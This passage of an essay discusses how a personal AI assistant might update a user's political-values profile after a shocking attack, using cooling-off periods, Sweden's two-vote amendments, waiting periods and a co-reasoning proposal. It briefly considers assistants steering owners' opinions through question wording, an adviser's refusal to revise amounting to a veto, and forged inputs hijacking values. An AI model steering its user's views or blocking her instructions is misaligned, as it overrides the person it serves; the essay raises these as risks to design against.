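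Low use doesn't prove that the rule fails. In an interview in Marketplace's *cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that sellers may be making better offers because buyers can back out. Three days may also be the wrong length. In the 1981 survey, 82% of buyers received the product only after the three days had passed, so by then they had learned little that could change their minds. The European Union's rule for distance purchases avoids this by giving buyers 14 days from the day the goods arrive (European Commission factsheet, 2017).

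For Ruth, the equivalent of the goods arriving might be the inquiry's first findings, or just a fortnight without the attack on the front page. Waiting is of little use, however long it lasts, if she learns nothing and stays just as frightened.

People are also reluctant to undo a decision. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison describes an online survey of 759 Australian consumers in which people offered a cooling-off period stuck with their choice, even when they considered the alternative better. Harrison proposes that a sale made at the customer's home should lapse unless the customer contacts the seller between 24 and 48 hours later to confirm it. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* gives some support for putting the delay before the commitment. Where there is a long wait before signing, as with retirement village contracts, people rarely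 cancel afterwards because those with doubts have already withdrawn.

The five-step procedure also puts the delay before the change, but the same reluctance then keeps the old profile in place. If Ruth has to take the initiative to confirm her new view, she may never get round to it, and the assistant would never update her profile. About 30% of the people in Harrison's study responded only when the seller contacted them and asked. Harrison would bar sellers from doing so because they want the sale, but an assistant with no stake in the answer should ask.

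The comparison also fails because a cooling-off period protects a buyer from pressure that ends when the salesperson leaves. Ruth will keep hearing about the attack for weeks, and unlike a sales pitch, the news may have given her a good reason to change her mind.

### Two votes with an election between them

Sweden's constitution has something very close to a provisional entry. Parliament, the Riksdag, must pass an amendment twice in identical wording, with an election in between. After the first vote the proposal is pending, and the old text stays in force. This process is meant to protect democracy and leave time for reflection, according to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*. The wait can be under six months. On May 20, 2026, the Riksdag first voted to make abortion a constitutional right, and it did so again on November 11, after the election, according to its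 *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026).

Thirteen American states have a similar rule for at least some amendments, and the second vote matters a good deal in those states. Ballotpedia's *When legislative party control changes, 81% of constitutional amendments failed* counts 132 amendments that passed a first vote between 2010 and 2024, of which 47 (36%) failed in the second session. The failure rate was 81% (17 of 21) when control of the legislature had changed hands and 27% when it hadn't.

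So the rule protects against a temporary majority that wants to write its views into the constitution. The figures are much weaker evidence that people turn against a proposal when they have time to reconsider, since most of the difference between 81% and 27% presumably comes from having different legislators. Even the 27% includes more than changes of mind, because an amendment can also fail when nobody schedules a vote, as happened to several in Pennsylvania.

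Unlike a legislature, Ruth has no election between her two answers. The same person answers both times, and she may repeat herself just to seem consistent. A country can also keep its existing constitution for six months without misrepresenting anyone, whereas an assistant that kept using Ruth's old profile would be writing letters for a view she says she has dropped. A provisional entry should therefore limit the assistant's use of the old profile as well as the new one.

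Sweden has just made its rule stricter. The Riksdag gave the change final approval in November (Karpmyr, 2026, *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*). According to the Riksdag, the second vote will now need two thirds of all members. ConstitutionNet, a website on constitutional reform, objected to the proposal because the higher bar would also apply to minor technical amendments. An assistant could easily make the same mistake with minor updates, but if Ruth says she no longer likes horror films, it should just believe her.

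### Waiting before a grave decision

The best evidence that a short delay can help comes from waiting periods for gun purchases, which several American states impose partly to prevent impulsive suicides. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* quotes an estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 7% to 11%. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* adds that waits of two to seven days seem to work best and that there is little evidence of an effect on homicides.

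A wait of a few days is a minor inconvenience for most buyers and may save a life. Almost nothing Ruth's assistant does is as irreversible as a death, so this is a much stronger reason to pause before the five-year pledge than before moving $40. The impulse in these cases also seems to pass within days, while a political reaction to an attack can last for months.

Waiting periods look worse when people have made up their minds before the wait begins. Canada used to require ten days between a written request for medical assistance in dying and the procedure. Two assessors could shorten the wait if the patient was about to die or lose the capacity to consent, as *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients’ loss of decision-making capacity* explains. In 2021 Canada dropped the wait for patients whose death was reasonably foreseeable. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for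 *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law* welcomed this. Some said patients had thought about the decision at length before signing anything, and that the ten days often just prolonged their suffering. One would have kept the wait because it gave families time.

In *Abortion policy implementation in Ireland*, all but one of the general practitioners interviewed wanted to abolish the country's three-day wait for an abortion or make it optional, though several thought it helped some patients. In a Swedish study, *Perspectives on Abortion Services, the Pre‐Abortion Visit, and Telemedicine Abortion*, only one participant said she had needed the waiting time to be sure.

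These are small interview studies, and people who had changed their minds would be less likely to appear in them. Still, they show that a fixed delay is hardest on people who had been considering the change long before the event. Ruth may have had doubts about her position on cameras for a year before the attack and never mentioned them. The assistant should ask how long she has been thinking about it and shorten the wait if she says "since last winter". The Canadian exception is also worth copying, because a wait that lasts until it is too late to act has the same effect as a refusal.

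### How a question can steer the answer

Some of the businesses in Sovern's survey told customers about the right to cancel, and others only gave them the written notice. Of the businesses that never mentioned the right, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those that mentioned it. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation." The sellers chose whether to mention it, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But Sovern suggests that hearing about the right may inform buyers who hadn't read the notice and also make backing out feel acceptable.

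The assistant's second question could have the same effect. "Now that things have calmed down, do you still want more surveillance?" suggests that a calm person wouldn't. "After what happened at the station, do you support the bill?" pushes her toward yes. "What do you think about police camera networks at the moment?" is better, especially if the assistant asked her that in the same words before the attack.

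The timing and order of questions also affect the answers. In the Cold War experiment about communist reporters, asking another question first nearly doubled the share of respondents who would let them in. The assistant therefore shouldn't ask Ruth right after showing her a story about the attack or reminding her of her three years of donations. It should get her answer first, then show her the old and new entries in case she wants to explain the difference.

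Bias in choosing which changes to question is harder to notice. If the assistant asks Ruth to confirm every move toward surveillance but accepts every move toward civil liberties without asking, her profile will drift toward civil liberties even if each question is neutral. The assistant should apply the same check to changes of similar size in either direction. It could also occasionally ask about opinions that haven't changed, so that being asked doesn't signal doubt.

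### Reasoning together

The assistant can learn from a single neutral question whether Ruth still holds her view, but little about why. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a fuller exchange between a person and a personalized AI adviser. He starts from what he calls the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that always follows its user's latest values will indulge her whims and lapses, while one that keeps to her original values will miss real changes.

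Lang's adviser keeps separate models of who the user is and who she wants to be. When she rejects its picture of her, the picture may have been wrong, she may have changed, or she may still hold the old value but disown it because it has become hard to live by. The adviser can tell the first two apart fairly easily if she is honest and knows herself well, because she will say "I never thought that" if the picture was wrong and "I no longer think that" if she has changed. But she may also say "I no longer think that" when she is disowning a value she still holds.

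That third case could be Ruth's. Lang points out that living up to one's values often requires sacrifices that feel intolerable when the time comes to make them. Opposing police cameras is easy in a quiet year. Just after an attack, Ruth can easily picture what might happen without them, and she might say that liberty doesn't matter much when she really means that defending it has become frightening.

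Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser has less authority than a guardian, but it can point out when what the user says now conflicts with what she said or did before, and it has to explain its doubts. She has to show that her values have changed, but not that the new ones are right. If the change is abrupt, large and poorly explained, the adviser can ask for more evidence. If the evidence stays unclear, it leaves its models unchanged until it learns more.

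Taking part in both the reasoning and the decision helps protect Ruth from someone hijacking her values. A forger might provoke her into one angry sentence, but she would still have to discuss why her values had changed, which should stop crude attempts. This would do less against the forged police logs, because Ruth would sincerely cite them as her reason. The assistant would have to check whether the logs were real.

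Lang says the adviser doesn't veto or coerce anyone, and only declines to revise its models without support. This is fair for an adviser that just talks, but if it also spends Ruth's money, declining to revise can amount to a veto. A failed conversation should therefore leave her profile provisional and never block an instruction. The higher burden for abrupt changes also favours people who explain themselves well. Someone who was at the station may have changed more deeply than anyone else and have the least to say about it. Lang allows for transformative experiences and accepts that some people can't give a ready answer, but leaves the design for users with little self-insight to future work.

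The adviser's questions can also implant an answer, which Lang calls the interference problem. The risk is greatest for users who consult the adviser constantly, have few other people to talk to and assume that it knows them better than they know themselves. He suggests that the adviser limit its influence by default, for example by using only text and sticking to factual claims in the least biasing words it can find. Ruth should also be free to skip the conversation. Co-reasoning is a philosophical proposal, and Lang doesn't test it on users.

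### What the owner can see and undo

Under *Guideline 14* of Microsoft's design guidelines for AI systems, developers should limit disruptive changes when a system adapts and consider how large and how fast the changes are. The guideline doesn't define "disruptive". Ruth might find it disruptive if her news changed overnight, or if her assistant kept drafting letters against a bill she had just praised.

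According to Microsoft, developers following the same set should also let a system learn from the user's actions over time, and either update it at once or tell the user how those actions will affect its future behaviour. The assistant can do both by telling Ruth immediately what it will do and then changing little. After her remark, it could reply that it has noted her view, hasn't altered her news, and would like to know what to do about the $40.

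She also needs a history she can read. Each entry should show what it replaced, when and why it changed, whether she dictated it or the assistant inferred it, and what the assistant has done because of it. The last item matters most when she wants to reverse a change, because restoring the old entry doesn't bring back three donations or recall a letter, and she can't decide what to repair without a list. Under European law, the 14-day right to cancel a purchase lasts up to a year when the seller hasn't clearly told the buyer about it. Similarly, an owner who never heard about an update should have much longer to contest it, and the company might refund any fees it earned from that update.

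Finally, Ruth can set the delay herself in a quiet month. She might choose 30 days for anything the assistant infers after an attack or the outbreak of a war, and two days for any pledge above $500. She should also say which events count, or the company will decide that for her. If she later wants a pledge made at once, the assistant reminds her of her rule, and she can keep it or drop it. A stronger version would hold her to the rule, but she would have to choose it explicitly, and it should cover only acts she can't undo.

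### A trial of three rules

A randomized trial could compare updating at once, updating after a fixed delay and updating only on confirmation. Researchers would have to recruit owners in a quiet period and wait for a major news event. They would randomly assign each owner's assistant to one of the three rules and give it a small budget of real money, say $10 a month, to donate to charity. Under the delay rule, the assistant would update the profile to the owner's latest stated view after 30 days without asking. Under the confirmation rule, it would update the profile only when the owner said yes.

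Six and twelve months after the event, the researchers would ask each owner whether, looking back, she would have wanted particular acts, such as a $10 gift in February to a campaign for more cameras. The list should include both what her assistant did and what it would have done under the other two rules, without saying which are which. Otherwise people may approve of whatever happened, as Harrison's consumers stuck with what they had chosen.

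The researchers should count how often the AI acted on a view the owner soon dropped separately from how often it acted against one she kept. A single average could make two rules look equal when one fails people whose fear passed and the other fails people who really changed. The researchers should also record how many questions each owner had to answer and how many owners gave up.

Later endorsement is a seriously flawed measure because an assistant can earn it by changing what its owner thinks. All three groups should therefore get the same selection of news. If their average opinions still differ a year later, the assistants have probably influenced their owners, and the endorsement rates are no longer a fair comparison.

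The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose owners endorse 70% of the acts under one rule and 80% under another. With one act per owner, researchers need about 290 owners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only one owner in five says anything after the event that would change a profile, they need about 1,450 per group, or 4,350 across three groups. Even then, the result would apply to only one event. Delay would do better in a trial held during a brief scare, while updating at once might do better during something like the summer of 2020, so researchers would need to study several events before recommending a rule for the next one.
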